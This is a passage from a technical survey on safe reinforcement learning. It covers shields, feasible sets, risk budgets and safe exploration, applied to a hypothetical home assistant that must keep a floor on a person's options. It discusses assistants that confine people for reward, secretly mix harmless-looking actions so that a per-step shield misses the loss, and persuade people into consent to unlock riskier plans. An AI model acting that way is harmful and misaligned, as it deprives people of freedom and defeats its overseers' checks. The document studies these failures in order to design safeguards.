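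The longer a harm can stay hidden, the further ahead a shield has to look. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested a shield that looks ahead a set number of steps. It permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within those steps is at most 5%, assuming the best choices after that action. In their crossroads task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in.

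| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe both with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead and with no shield. In a third task, which involved avoiding another aircraft, looking more than 25 steps ahead made no difference. Losses of human options can stay hidden for a long time. If an assistant cancels someone's lease, for example, that person can still use every room until the notice period ends.

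A shield can also judge a whole stretch of behavior instead of a single step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to cross a simulated town. The agent repeats its previous move 30% of the time, so it may turn away from pedestrians too late. (An "option" in the title is a multi-step behavior of the agent, not a choice open to a person.) The method learns to estimate the probability that the agent reaches the next intersection without a violation. Compared with a one-step shield, it cut violations during training by 98% when the estimate was learned beforehand and by 75% when it was learned as the agent trained.

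That is a large improvement, but the estimate ignores everything after the intersection. If each stretch were one day in the house, Stack would get a perfect score. The method also makes risky choices less likely without forbidding them. Suppose that on 90% of days a policy picks a plan with a 50% chance of being safe, and on the other days it picks a fully safe plan. After the correction, it still picks the risky plan on about 82% of days.

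### Computing the feasible set

A state is feasible if at least one policy can keep the floor from then on. To find these states, we can ask how large the worst future shortfall would be if the assistant did its best to avoid one:

$$W(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t,a_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The feasible set contains every state with $W(s)=0$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use the same definition for a robot's peak harm. Searching all future plans directly is hopeless, since four plans a day allow about $10^{18}$ different months. A recursion avoids the search by storing one number for each state and action:

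$$Q(s,a)=\max\{\ell(s,a),\ W(s')\},\qquad W(s)=\min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If several next states are possible, we take the largest $W$ among them. The worst future shortfall after an action is therefore the larger of the current shortfall and the worst one still to come.

The house has two states, a normal morning and a morning after Stack. We start with $W=0$ in both and apply the recursion until $W$ stops changing.

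| State and plan | $Q$ after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal morning, Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal morning, Partial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal morning, Stack | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal morning, Blocked | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Morning after Stack, Blocked | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Round 1 is the one-step check that permitted Stack. It also sets $W$ to 2 for the morning after Stack, and round 2 passes that value back to Stack. The shield permits the plans with $Q=0$, which are Open and Partial. The assistant then picks Partial every day and earns 3.

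Starting from zero matters, because the recursion has more than one solution. If we had started with $W=2$ in both states, every plan would have kept a value of 2 and the shield would have blocked them all. Learning algorithms, which start from arbitrary guesses, need a version with a single solution. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, use a discounted one to stop a simulated warehouse robot from undoing finished steps, such as dropping an item it has just picked up. For the floor it would read

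$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,m(s,a)+\gamma\max\{m(s,a),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\},$$

where $m=f-b$ is the floor minus the person's options. Unlike the shortfall, $m$ goes below zero when there is room to spare, so a network can learn how close the person is to the floor. The shield permits actions with $Q\le 0$.

Discounting can make the shield miss distant losses. Suppose the person will have 3 bits every day until an unavoidable day with 0 bits, $k$ days from now. The recursion then gives $3\gamma^k-1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this drops below zero at $k=11$, so the shield would treat a certain loss 11 days away as safe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same error starts at 110 days. Rietz and colleagues note that the discounted solution approaches the exact one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

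From a feasible state, the assistant's own policy may still break the floor. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines a separate feasible set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy never breaks the constraint. This suggests a shield that needs less computation. The designer picks one simple fallback policy, such as Open every day, and the shield permits an action only if the fallback could still keep the floor afterwards. This shield is safe but may be stricter than necessary, because a poor fallback rules out states from which a better policy could keep the floor.

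### What different shields guarantee

#### Shields that allow no violations

Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game. The environment can make any move the model allows, the system responds with an action, and the system loses if it reaches a forbidden state. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in the winning region, the set of states from which it can always avoid losing. In one example, a valve fills a 100-liter tank at up to 2 liters per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 liters can flow in before the valve can close again, so the shield blocks it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters.

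This gives the strongest guarantee of any shield. No violation occurs during training or use, whatever action the policy proposes. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but the guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do.

However, the shield treats a remote chance of falling below the floor the same as a certainty. If every plan carries a 0.1% chance that a lock jams and traps the person the next day, no state in the house is feasible.

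#### Shields that limit the probability of a violation

Probabilistic shields accept some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) described an early version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. It used formal verification to compute the risk of each decision and aimed to keep an agent safe with high probability. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the 2020 version of that approach has no formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice.

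A limit on each decision's risk is weak because it ignores the risk already taken, as Brorholt and colleagues say of their own shield. Small risks add up, as they do under a daily chance constraint. If the shield permits a plan with a 5% chance of confining the person, using it daily gives about a 79% chance of at least one confinement within 30 days.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues fix this by giving the assistant a risk budget that shrinks as it takes risks. The shield first computes $\beta(s)$, the smallest achievable probability of ever breaching the floor from state $s$. This is 1 if the floor is already broken, and otherwise

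$$\beta(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

The state also includes the remaining budget $q$. With each action, the assistant decides how much budget to carry into each possible next state, subject to two rules:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q(s),\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

In words, the expected budget can't grow, and every state must receive at least its unavoidable risk. Suppose the household's budget is 10% and the assistant uses the plan with the 5% risk. If nothing goes wrong, the remaining budget is $(0.10-0.05)/0.95$, or about 5.3%. A second use leaves about 0.3%, so the shield blocks a third use.

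The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state provably stays within the starting budget, both during training and afterwards. In six simulated tasks with up to about 100,000 states, the shielded agent stayed within its limits throughout and earned more reward than both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The method needs the true transition probabilities, but only for the part of the world that affects safety, so the shield in the Pac-Man task could ignore the coins. Similarly, a shield for the house would have to model doors and furniture but could ignore dust.

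A bound on the probability of ever breaching the floor suits short episodes better than continuous use in a household. If a 0.1% daily risk is unavoidable, a breach is eventually certain, and no policy can satisfy a budget below 100%. The designer would have to apply the bound to a fixed period and include the date in the state. Like a count of violations, the bound doesn't account for how deep a breach is unless the designer sets separate budgets for different depths.

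Two later methods need less information. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is, and estimate the probabilities from experience. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of how safe a backup policy would be. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

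#### Learned filters

A robot with many joints has too many possible states to list, so FAITH learns $Q$ by trial and error. It trains a second network to filter each proposed action, changing it as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm acceptable. When no safe action exists, the filter aims for the least harm. In a test where a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, the filter reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the reward earned without it.

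Zhang and colleagues say that the learned $Q$ is a practical estimate, not a formal certificate. Their proof that filtering preserves the best achievable reward assumes a perfect filter. A home assistant would probably need a learned filter like this one, since no one has an exact model of a household, and it would then lose the formal guarantee that is the main attraction of a shield.

### The person is part of the model

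Because the person's actions also affect the next state, the shield needs some assumption about them. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this assumption as a set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of actions that the person might take, which the designer can make as wide or narrow as they like. Applied to the floor, its recursion becomes a game in which the person makes the worst possible move within that set:

$$W(s)=\min_{a^R}\ \max_{a^H\in\mathcal{A}(s)}\ \max\{\ell(s,a^R),\ W(s')\}.$$

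Its main theorem guarantees safety for every sequence of human actions inside the set, if the starting state is safe. The guarantee no longer applies once the person does something outside the set.

Planning for every action the person could take gives the broadest guarantee, but it may leave the shield with no action to permit. Suppose the person can bolt the bedroom door from the inside and throw the key out of the window. No plan can keep the floor if they do that, so no state is feasible. Robots that avoid collisions have a milder form of this problem. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how planning for the worst case around people makes robots brake unnecessarily and stall their tasks. But a robot can often prevent a collision by stopping, and stopping doesn't prevent people from locking themselves in. The more freedom a person has to make irreversible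 choices, the harder it is to guarantee a floor against their worst behavior.

Restricting the set to predicted behavior makes the shield usable, but its guarantee then depends on the prediction being right, and even a small daily chance of error adds up over a year. Guarantees about goal-based power have the same limitation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guaranteed lower bounds apply to the robot's model of the person, and that extending them to the actual person would require a bound on the model's error.

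Some methods balance caution against reliance on predictions of human behavior. In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025), the robot plans for the worst human action within bounds around its prediction, and narrower bounds make it less cautious and more reliant on the prediction. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the robot automatically leaves more room when the person's behavior is hard to predict. Both deal with physical safety. For a floor on options, the bounds would also have to cover slower choices, such as whether someone renews a passport.

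A shield for human options has to predict the next state from what the person is likely to do, but score that state by everything the person could do. It's easy to confuse these two sets of actions. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) confirms in a small model that if only one action is available, empowerment is 0 bits at every horizon, however much the world changes. A designer who scored the state using only the predicted action would repeat the problem with effective empowerment, which was 0 bits for the person who always went to the kitchen.

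### When people give up options on purpose

People often choose to have fewer options for a while, as a pilot does by landing, and a strict floor on empowerment could forbid that. The shield should therefore restrict only the assistant's actions, because blocking the person's choice would take away an option they wanted.

Filters that change human actions can work well for other purposes. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a car racing simulator that adjusts the driver's steering and pedals just enough to prevent a crash or a run off the track. In a test with 83 people, it improved safety and satisfaction over unassisted driving without reducing the drivers' sense of agency. It also gave drivers more agency and comfort than a conventional filter that takes over at the last possible moment. But racing drivers presumably want to stay on the track, so the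 filter mostly helped them do what they were already trying to do, whereas a filter that kept a pilot from landing would work against the pilot.

Leaving the person's actions alone still requires a rule for deciding which losses count against the assistant. One possible rule compares the person's options after both have acted, $b_{\text{actual}}$, with what they would have been if the person had done the same thing and the assistant had stood still, $b_{\text{idle}}$:

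$$\ell_R=\max\big(0,\ \min(f,\,b_{\text{idle}})-b_{\text{actual}}\big).$$

If the person bolts their own door, both values are 0 and the assistant has caused no shortfall. If the assistant blocks the door of someone who would otherwise have had 3 bits, it has caused a shortfall of 2 bits. This rule also helps with worst-case planning, because a person who throws away their key no longer makes every state infeasible.

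The rule has gaps. If the assistant throws out the spare key on Monday and the person loses their own on Tuesday, neither day's comparison shows a shortfall caused by the assistant. The rule also misses persuasion, because an assistant that talks someone into bolting the door gets the same score as one that said nothing. Oberman's measure of an adviser's power accounts for persuasion by comparing what happens with the adviser to what would have happened if the person had followed their usual policy without one. But a shield using this baseline would need a good model of what the person does without the assistant.

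Sometimes the person needs the assistant's help to give up options, as when the tourists need someone to close the submarine's hatch. Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot guided by their measure of power would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. A shield could similarly allow such actions when the person consents, by recording consent as part of the state. But in the house, Blocked earns the assistant 9 more reward per day than Partial, so if consent unlocks Blocked, training would favor an assistant that is good at getting people to say yes. The exception seems reasonable only if the assistant earns nothing extra when the person agrees.

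### What it costs to check every action

To check a candidate action, the shield must measure the person's options in each state that could follow. If outcomes are certain, this often takes little computation, because a search can count the places the person can reach without listing every route to them. If outcomes are noisy, it takes much more, because the empowerment calculation uses a table with one row for each sequence of actions the person could take. With 4 possible moves and a horizon of 10 steps, the table has about a million rows. If there are 1,000 possible end states and the calculation passes over the table 100 times, scoring one state takes about $10^{11}$ operations, and comparing ten candidate actions takes about $10^{12}$.

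A frozen measure lets the designer do this work in advance and store the results. But the number of states doubles with every door that can be open or closed, so a house with 8 rooms and 20 doors has about 8 million states. Oh and colleagues note that the time and memory needed to solve the recursion for the feasible set on a grid also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Faster approximations exist for both calculations, but each adds error to the shield. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists real-time computation, an accurate model and good sensors among the requirements for any such guarantee.

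If the measure depends on the assistant's policy, stored results go out of date because the shield is part of that policy. In the two-button example, the assistant secretly mixes honoring and reversing the person's presses in equal parts, so the person has 0 bits. If the shield blocks reversing, the person has 1 bit. But if the shield then checks reversing alone, that also gives 1 bit, so the shield permits it again and the even mix can return. A shield that judges actions one at a time can't prevent this loss, because each action is harmless on its own and the loss comes from secretly mixing them.

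## What is guaranteed while the assistant is still learning?

Most of the methods so far guarantee very little while the assistant is learning. Lagrangian training only guarantees something about the final policy, or about an average over many policies, so the assistant may repeatedly confine someone during training. That is harmless in a simulator, but if the assistant learns in a person's home, that person lives through every policy it tries, so a useful guarantee has to cover all of them. Such guarantees exist, but they require a safe policy to start from, and "safe" usually means safe on average.

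### Shortfalls that cancel and shortfalls that don't

Suppose the assistant runs one policy per day for $K$ days, and the person's options average $\bar b_k$ bits under the policy of day $k$. There are two ways to add up how badly training broke the floor:

$$\text{weak violation}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}(f-\bar b_k)\Big),\qquad \text{strong violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\ f-\bar b_k).$$

The weak violation subtracts surpluses on good days from shortfalls on bad ones, while the strong violation counts only the shortfalls. Once Lagrangian training on the three-plan house has settled into its cycle, 300 days contain 100 Blocked days, each 2 bits below the floor, and 200 Open days, each 1 bit above it. The weak violation is therefore 0, and the strong violation is 200 bit-days.

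The earlier bound on the accumulated deficit applies to weak violation. Strong violation in that run grows by 2 bit-days every three days for as long as training lasts. With last-iterate convergence, strong violation grows more and more slowly because each new policy comes closer to the floor, but the total can still be large.

Strong violation rules out cancelling between policies but not within a single policy. The two-to-one lottery between Open and Blocked is a single policy, so it adds nothing to strong violation on any day. Here too, the designer has to limit the shortfall instead of the average.

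### Why safe learning needs a safe start

An assistant with three unlabeled plans and no other information has a one-in-three chance of picking Blocked on its first day, and no algorithm can lower that chance. More generally, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumptions about the unknown environment.

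Methods meant to guarantee safety from the start therefore begin with a policy the designer already trusts. Every other policy is judged by the worst outcome still consistent with the data. As data come in, the worst case usually improves, and more policies qualify.

This works only if the assistant can also use the data to predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried. If it learns on Open days which rooms each door leads to, it can work out what closing four doors would do before it closes any. If it could learn about a plan only by trying it, no number of Open days would let it judge Partial safe.

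#### Being able to go back

An early method of this kind kept options open for the learning system itself. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required that an agent recalled at a random time be able to return to its home state with at least a set probability. They proved that deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. It then finds the best way home from each state and plans the exploration by solving a constrained decision process.

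They also required a single return plan that works across the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. A way back exists in both, but the agent doesn't know which one to take. The same problem applies to a person's options. An exit that someone can't identify is of little use to them, but a calculation with full knowledge of the house would still count it.

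In a simulation based on real terrain data, a rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars where it could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain after 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of being able to return | Uncertainty removed (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

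The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that checked whether it could return using only its average beliefs about the terrain did just as badly, even at the 98% level.

This is encouraging for robots but less so for assistants. A rover that traps itself stops learning, so the constraint also helps it learn. An assistant that traps a person can keep collecting reward. Returnability also differs from a floor on empowerment. In the three-plan house, Blocked is completely reversible because every plan is available again the next morning, so a return constraint would permit it every day. But a return constraint would discourage an assistant from throwing away the only key, which a floor on today's options might not prevent, so a designer may well want both.

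#### Learning from failures

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assumed much less. Their agent needs only a signal when a catastrophic failure occurs, not a safe policy or a model. It learns to estimate each action's probability of failure, and training deliberately raises that estimate for actions the current policy favors. Before acting, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

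A proven upper bound on the failure probability holds after every policy update. It equals the chosen limit plus a sampling error and a term for how much the policy changed, minus a term for the overestimation. The policy-change term can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical limit of 0.01 on each policy change, the average overestimate would have to be about 14 times the largest change in expected risk at any state to offset it.

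In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Even with the limit set to zero, it failed quite often early on because its risk estimate was poor. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes, which would take well over a year in someone's home at one episode per day. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns only from failing cannot avoid failure entirely.

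### Zero violation from a known safe policy

If a safe policy is already known, the strong violation can be exactly zero. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems small enough to list every state, including those with several task rewards and several constraints. Each member of a household could therefore have a separate empowerment floor.

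In each episode, their algorithm proposes a candidate policy, using optimistic estimates of reward so that it has a reason to explore. It then computes $u$, the highest expected cost the candidate could have given the data so far. If $u$ exceeds the limit $d$, the algorithm tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode and runs the safe policy, whose expected cost is $c_0$, with probability

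$$\psi=\frac{u-d}{u-c_0}.$$

Even if the candidate turns out to be as bad as $u$, the expected cost of the mixture is then exactly $d$.

Suppose the house has a limit of 0.2 bits on the average shortfall, and Open is the safe policy, with no shortfall. On the first day the assistant knows nothing about its candidate, so $u$ takes its worst possible value, 2 bits. The formula gives $\psi=1.8/2$, so the assistant uses Open with 90% probability and tries the candidate otherwise. If it tries the candidate and the candidate is Blocked, the person spends the day in one room, but the violation is still zero because the expected shortfall was 0.2 bits. "Zero violation" means that every policy's expected shortfall was within the limit before the random choice was made, so a person can still fall below the floor.

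What the theorems promise depends on how much the designer knows beforehand. Each holds with high probability over the whole of training.

| Known before training | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| A policy with room to spare, and its costs | No policy violates the limit |
| The policy, but not its costs | The same, after an estimation phase that runs only the safe policy |
| Only that such a policy exists | Violations occur only in the estimation phase, and a constant bounds their total |

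The estimation phases can be very long. In the house, suppose the assistant knows that Open is safe but not how safe, and the designer plans for 100,000 days and accepts a 5% chance of error. The paper's stopping rule then requires about 7,150 Open days, nearly 20 years, even if none of them has any shortfall. A sharper test would need far fewer, since 299 independent days without a breach are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a breach is below 1%.

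The total in the last row of the table is constant only in that it doesn't grow with further training. For a task with 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a safety margin of one unit of cost, the estimation phase could take on the order of 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and any of them may violate the limit. The "safe" policy this phase produces is a random choice among all the policies tried during it, some of which may break the limit.

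Learning takes longer when the safe policy's cost is close to the limit, even if the designer knows everything in the first row. Halving this margin can multiply the reward error by four, and the assistant then needs 16 times as many episodes to bring the error back down. If the shortfall limit is zero, there is no margin and the theorems don't apply. The theorems also assume a fixed cost for each state and action, so a designer would have to keep the measure of the person's options fixed during learning.

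### Letting the safe set grow

A house has too many states to list, and Vignola and colleagues treat the harder case of continuous states and actions. Their method draws many sample models of the environment to represent uncertainty about it. A policy qualifies only if its expected cost stays within a slightly tightened limit in every sample model.

In the house, the kitchen door might be the only way to the bathroom in some sampled models but not in others. The assistant can't close that door while doing so would put the person below the floor in any model. As it watches people move around on Open days, it corrects the models that don't match what it sees. Eventually Partial leaves four rooms open in every model and joins the safe set, but Blocked never joins it.

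The method also requires each policy to pass through situations where the models are still uncertain, so that the assistant keeps learning. When no safe policy would let the assistant learn enough, it stops exploring and keeps the best policy it has found.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the policy in every episode meets the limit on expected cost. It assumes that random disturbances are Gaussian, that the real environment differs from the designer's initial model by no more than a stated bound, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every environment within that bound. A second theorem, which needs further smoothness conditions, guarantees that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy.

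That optimality holds only among policies the assistant can reach from its safe start through a continuous series of safe policies. In the two-button example, an assistant that starts by honoring the person's presses could never move to reversing them, because the mixtures in between fall below the floor, even though both policies give the person 1 bit. This loses nothing here, but in a larger problem it could keep the assistant from reaching a better policy.

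The number of sampled models the theorem requires grows very quickly with the number of state variables. For 95% confidence and moderate values of the other constants, it requires about half a million models with four variables and about 79 billion with eight. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer are enough in practice.

The method kept within the limit in every episode of two simulated balancing tasks, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. Another test used a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. The car started from a policy learned from recorded drives, then improved on it without breaking its limit on collision energy. This is probably the best evidence that safe learning can work outside a simulator, though it comes from three training runs with one car.

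Someone has to put the car back at the start after each episode, but nobody can reset a household this way once the assistant has lost a key or moved the furniture. A return constraint like Moldovan and Abbeel's might solve this problem by ensuring that the assistant can restore the house on its own.

### Limiting each training step

A third approach leaves the learning algorithm largely as it is and corrects its updates. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write $V$ for the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, which is negative when there is room to spare. If ordinary training would move the policy's parameters in direction $g$, their method moves them in the direction $\xi$ that solves

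$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\|\xi-g\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V+\nabla V^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0.$$

The term $\nabla V^\top\xi$ predicts how much the step would raise the cost. A policy well below the limit is allowed to take a step that raises its cost a little. The allowed increase shrinks as the policy approaches the limit, and a policy already over the limit must take a step that lowers its cost. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the allowed increase shrinks and how strongly the method discourages large steps.

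If training starts from a safe policy, with high probability the violation stays below a small tolerance through a given number of updates. The tolerance depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks with more trial runs. If training starts from an unsafe policy, the bound on the violation is multiplied by $1-\alpha h$ at each update, where $h$ is the step size, until it is near the tolerance.

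They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training.

| Task | Safety limit | Chance of leaving it per episode, target | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balanced over the feet | 10% | 520 million |
| Humanoid squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 590 million |
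| Humanoid crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 790 million |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena edge | 5% | 790 million |

On the walking task, the method had far fewer violations than ordinary training and ended with similar reward. On squatting, it was safer than both constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian. Ordinary training with a well-weighted safety penalty did about as well on squatting, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks. Designers have the same trouble weighting a bonus for options. The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

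The theory explains little of this success. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments don't meet some of its conditions, including the required number of trial runs per update. With their settings for squatting, the bound on an initial violation would shrink by only about 6% over all of training. They also trained on a discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, their formula bounds the chance of a violation at about 300% when the trained limit is met. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, this bound guarantees nothing.

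The targets also allow many violations over a whole training run. The squatting run was equivalent to about 1.2 million full episodes, so if every policy had met the 10% target exactly, the robot would still have dropped below its height limit in about 118,000 of them. That many violations is acceptable for a simulated robot, but hardly acceptable if they affect a person.

### Which safe start does an assistant have?

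Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller as the safe start for a self-driving car. The obvious counterpart for an assistant is to do nothing. In the three-plan house, this works if standing still leaves every door open, because the person then has 3 bits of empowerment and the minimum is 2.

But doing nothing is a safe start only if the person is above the floor without help. Suppose the person uses a wheelchair and can't open the doors alone. If the assistant stands still, they can reach only one room and have 0 bits of empowerment, as on a Blocked day. Inaction is therefore least likely to be safe for the people who most need an assistant. It can also stop being safe halfway through a job. If the assistant freezes while moving furniture through the hallway, the hallway stays blocked.

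The designer could instead start from a simple routine, such as opening any door the person approaches and moving nothing else. This seems the most promising choice for a home, because people can inspect the routine and test it under supervision. It still needs a margin above the floor. If the floor were 3 bits, even Open would have no margin, and the theorems of Li and colleagues and of Vignola and colleagues would not apply, because they need a safe start.

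Simulation is the main alternative, and for most of the learning it is clearly better. The assistant can confine a simulated person thousands of times without harm, so the designer mostly needs a guarantee about the final policy. But it is hard to know how much the simulation differs from the real home. Vignola and colleagues allow the initial model to come from a simulator, but the designer must supply a bound on its mismatch with the real environment. For the humanoid, Mestres and colleagues could randomize friction, pushes and sensor errors within plausible ranges, but it is much less clear what range would cover how a person reacts to an assistant that keeps closing doors. If the designer makes the bound wide enough to be sure it covers the real home, there may be no policy that is safe in every environment the bound allows.

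A sensible order would be to train the assistant in simulation, test it in a few supervised homes, and allow further learning only from a policy that kept empowerment well above the minimum in those homes. During the first weeks, someone who visits each morning and can reopen the doors would limit any confinement to about a day, a limit that none of these theorems guarantees.

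## What happens when no policy can keep the floor?

Most of the methods so far have no sensible default when no policy can keep the floor. A Lagrangian method keeps raising the penalty on shortfall, and a shield has no action left to permit. The designer therefore has to choose in advance how the assistant will behave. When the floor protects a person's options, the best choice is probably to minimize the total shortfall and use task reward only to choose among the plans that achieve this minimum.

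Suppose builders start work in the three-plan house. For 100 days, Open and Partial each leave the person two rooms (1 bit), and Blocked leaves one room (0 bits). The rewards are still 0, 3 and 12, and the floor is still 2 bits, so no plan meets the floor.

### Telling the causes apart

The floor may have been unattainable from the start, for example because the person lives in a two-room flat. It may have been attainable at first and become unattainable later, either through the assistant's own actions or because someone else, such as a builder, changed the house. Or a policy that keeps the floor may exist, but training has failed to find it.

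Yang and colleagues distinguish infeasible states from infeasible policies. An infeasible policy breaks the constraint from a state where another policy might keep it. In their braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps violated the constraint and one trained for 10,000 steps kept it, so the first failure was due to the policy, not the state. A controller that planned only five steps ahead needed a longer planning horizon rather than more training.

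A designer can tell the causes apart by ignoring the task reward and looking for the policy with the smallest shortfall below the floor. In a small problem, a linear program finds it exactly. If the smallest shortfall is already positive from the starting state, the floor was never attainable. If it is zero from the starting state but positive from the current one, the assistant has entered an infeasible state. If it is zero from both, the solver has failed.

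In a large problem, the designer has to train a policy to minimize shortfall. If that policy keeps the floor, the floor is attainable. If it doesn't, the designer can't conclude that the floor is unattainable, because training may have failed again. The SafeExplorer audit had the same ambiguity.

The Lagrangian can sometimes prove that a floor is unattainable. The best Lagrangian score at any multiplier is an upper bound on the problem's value, which Paternain and colleagues set to minus infinity when no policy satisfies the constraints. In the house, every plan earns at least 0, so if some policy kept the floor, the upper bound would also be at least 0. During the works, with a multiplier of 8, Partial scores $3-8=-5$ and Blocked scores $12-16=-4$. The best score is negative, so no policy can keep the floor. This proof needs the true maximum, because a solver that misses the best policy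 could report a negative score even when the floor is attainable.

The multiplier can rise even when some policy can keep the floor. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a minimum on task success that an untrained robot can't yet meet, so the multiplier grows at the start of training. Training can also have trouble recovering from a policy that violates the constraint. *CSPO* shows how standard Lagrangian updates may overshoot and oscillate where the constraint is very sensitive to the policy, and it adjusts the size of the correction to that sensitivity.

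### What the methods do by default

Suppose the designer sets a floor on average options and keeps updating the multiplier after deployment, with a step size of 1. The multiplier starts at 4, the correct value in the normal house. If the person gets the maximum of 1 bit every day, options fall short of the floor by 1 bit per day, and the multiplier reaches 104 after 100 days.

The three-plan assistant would do slightly worse than this. During the works, Partial gives only 1 bit more than Blocked and earns 9 less, so the assistant picks Blocked until the multiplier passes 9. The person spends the first three days in one room, and the multiplier ends at 107.

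By then, the assistant would give up a day's reward of 12 to gain about 0.11 bits. After the builders leave, it picks Open every day and earns nothing. Open is 1 bit above the floor, so the multiplier falls by 1 per day and takes about 100 days to return to 4. The person's options average 2 bits over the whole period, so the averaged floor is met. But the extra rooms come after the building works, when the person is no longer short of rooms.

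With a limit on average shortfall, the multiplier takes even longer to recover. If the limit is 0.2 bits and the shortfall is 1 bit per day, the multiplier rises by 0.8 per day to 84, then falls by 0.2 per day and takes 400 days to return to 4. The high multiplier does less damage in the house, because it makes the assistant choose Partial, which still earns 3.

Control engineers call this problem integral windup. They usually cap the accumulated value or stop updating it while the target is out of reach. With a cap of 10, the multiplier would take six days after the works to return to 4. But while the multiplier is at its cap, it is a fixed weight on the empowerment bonus, and a large enough task reward can outweigh that bonus.

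A shield fails immediately because every plan during the works has a shortfall of at least 1 bit, which leaves the list of permitted plans empty. A filter that replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one has nothing to choose from either. Zhang and colleagues, who built the learned filter FAITH, point out that this kind of correction is undefined when no safe action exists. The software will still do something, such as freeze or pass the original action through, which the designer may not have chosen deliberately.

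The running budget of Sootla and colleagues has a different weakness. Once the assistant has exceeded the budget, it receives the same penalty whatever it does, so it has no incentive to choose a small further shortfall over a total loss of the person's options.

### Minimizing harm in infeasible states

Feasibility-aware methods use one objective in feasible states and another in infeasible ones:

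$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(s)\ \text{ subject to }\ M^\pi(s)=0\quad\text{if } s \text{ is feasible},\qquad \min_\pi M^\pi(s)\quad\text{otherwise}.$$

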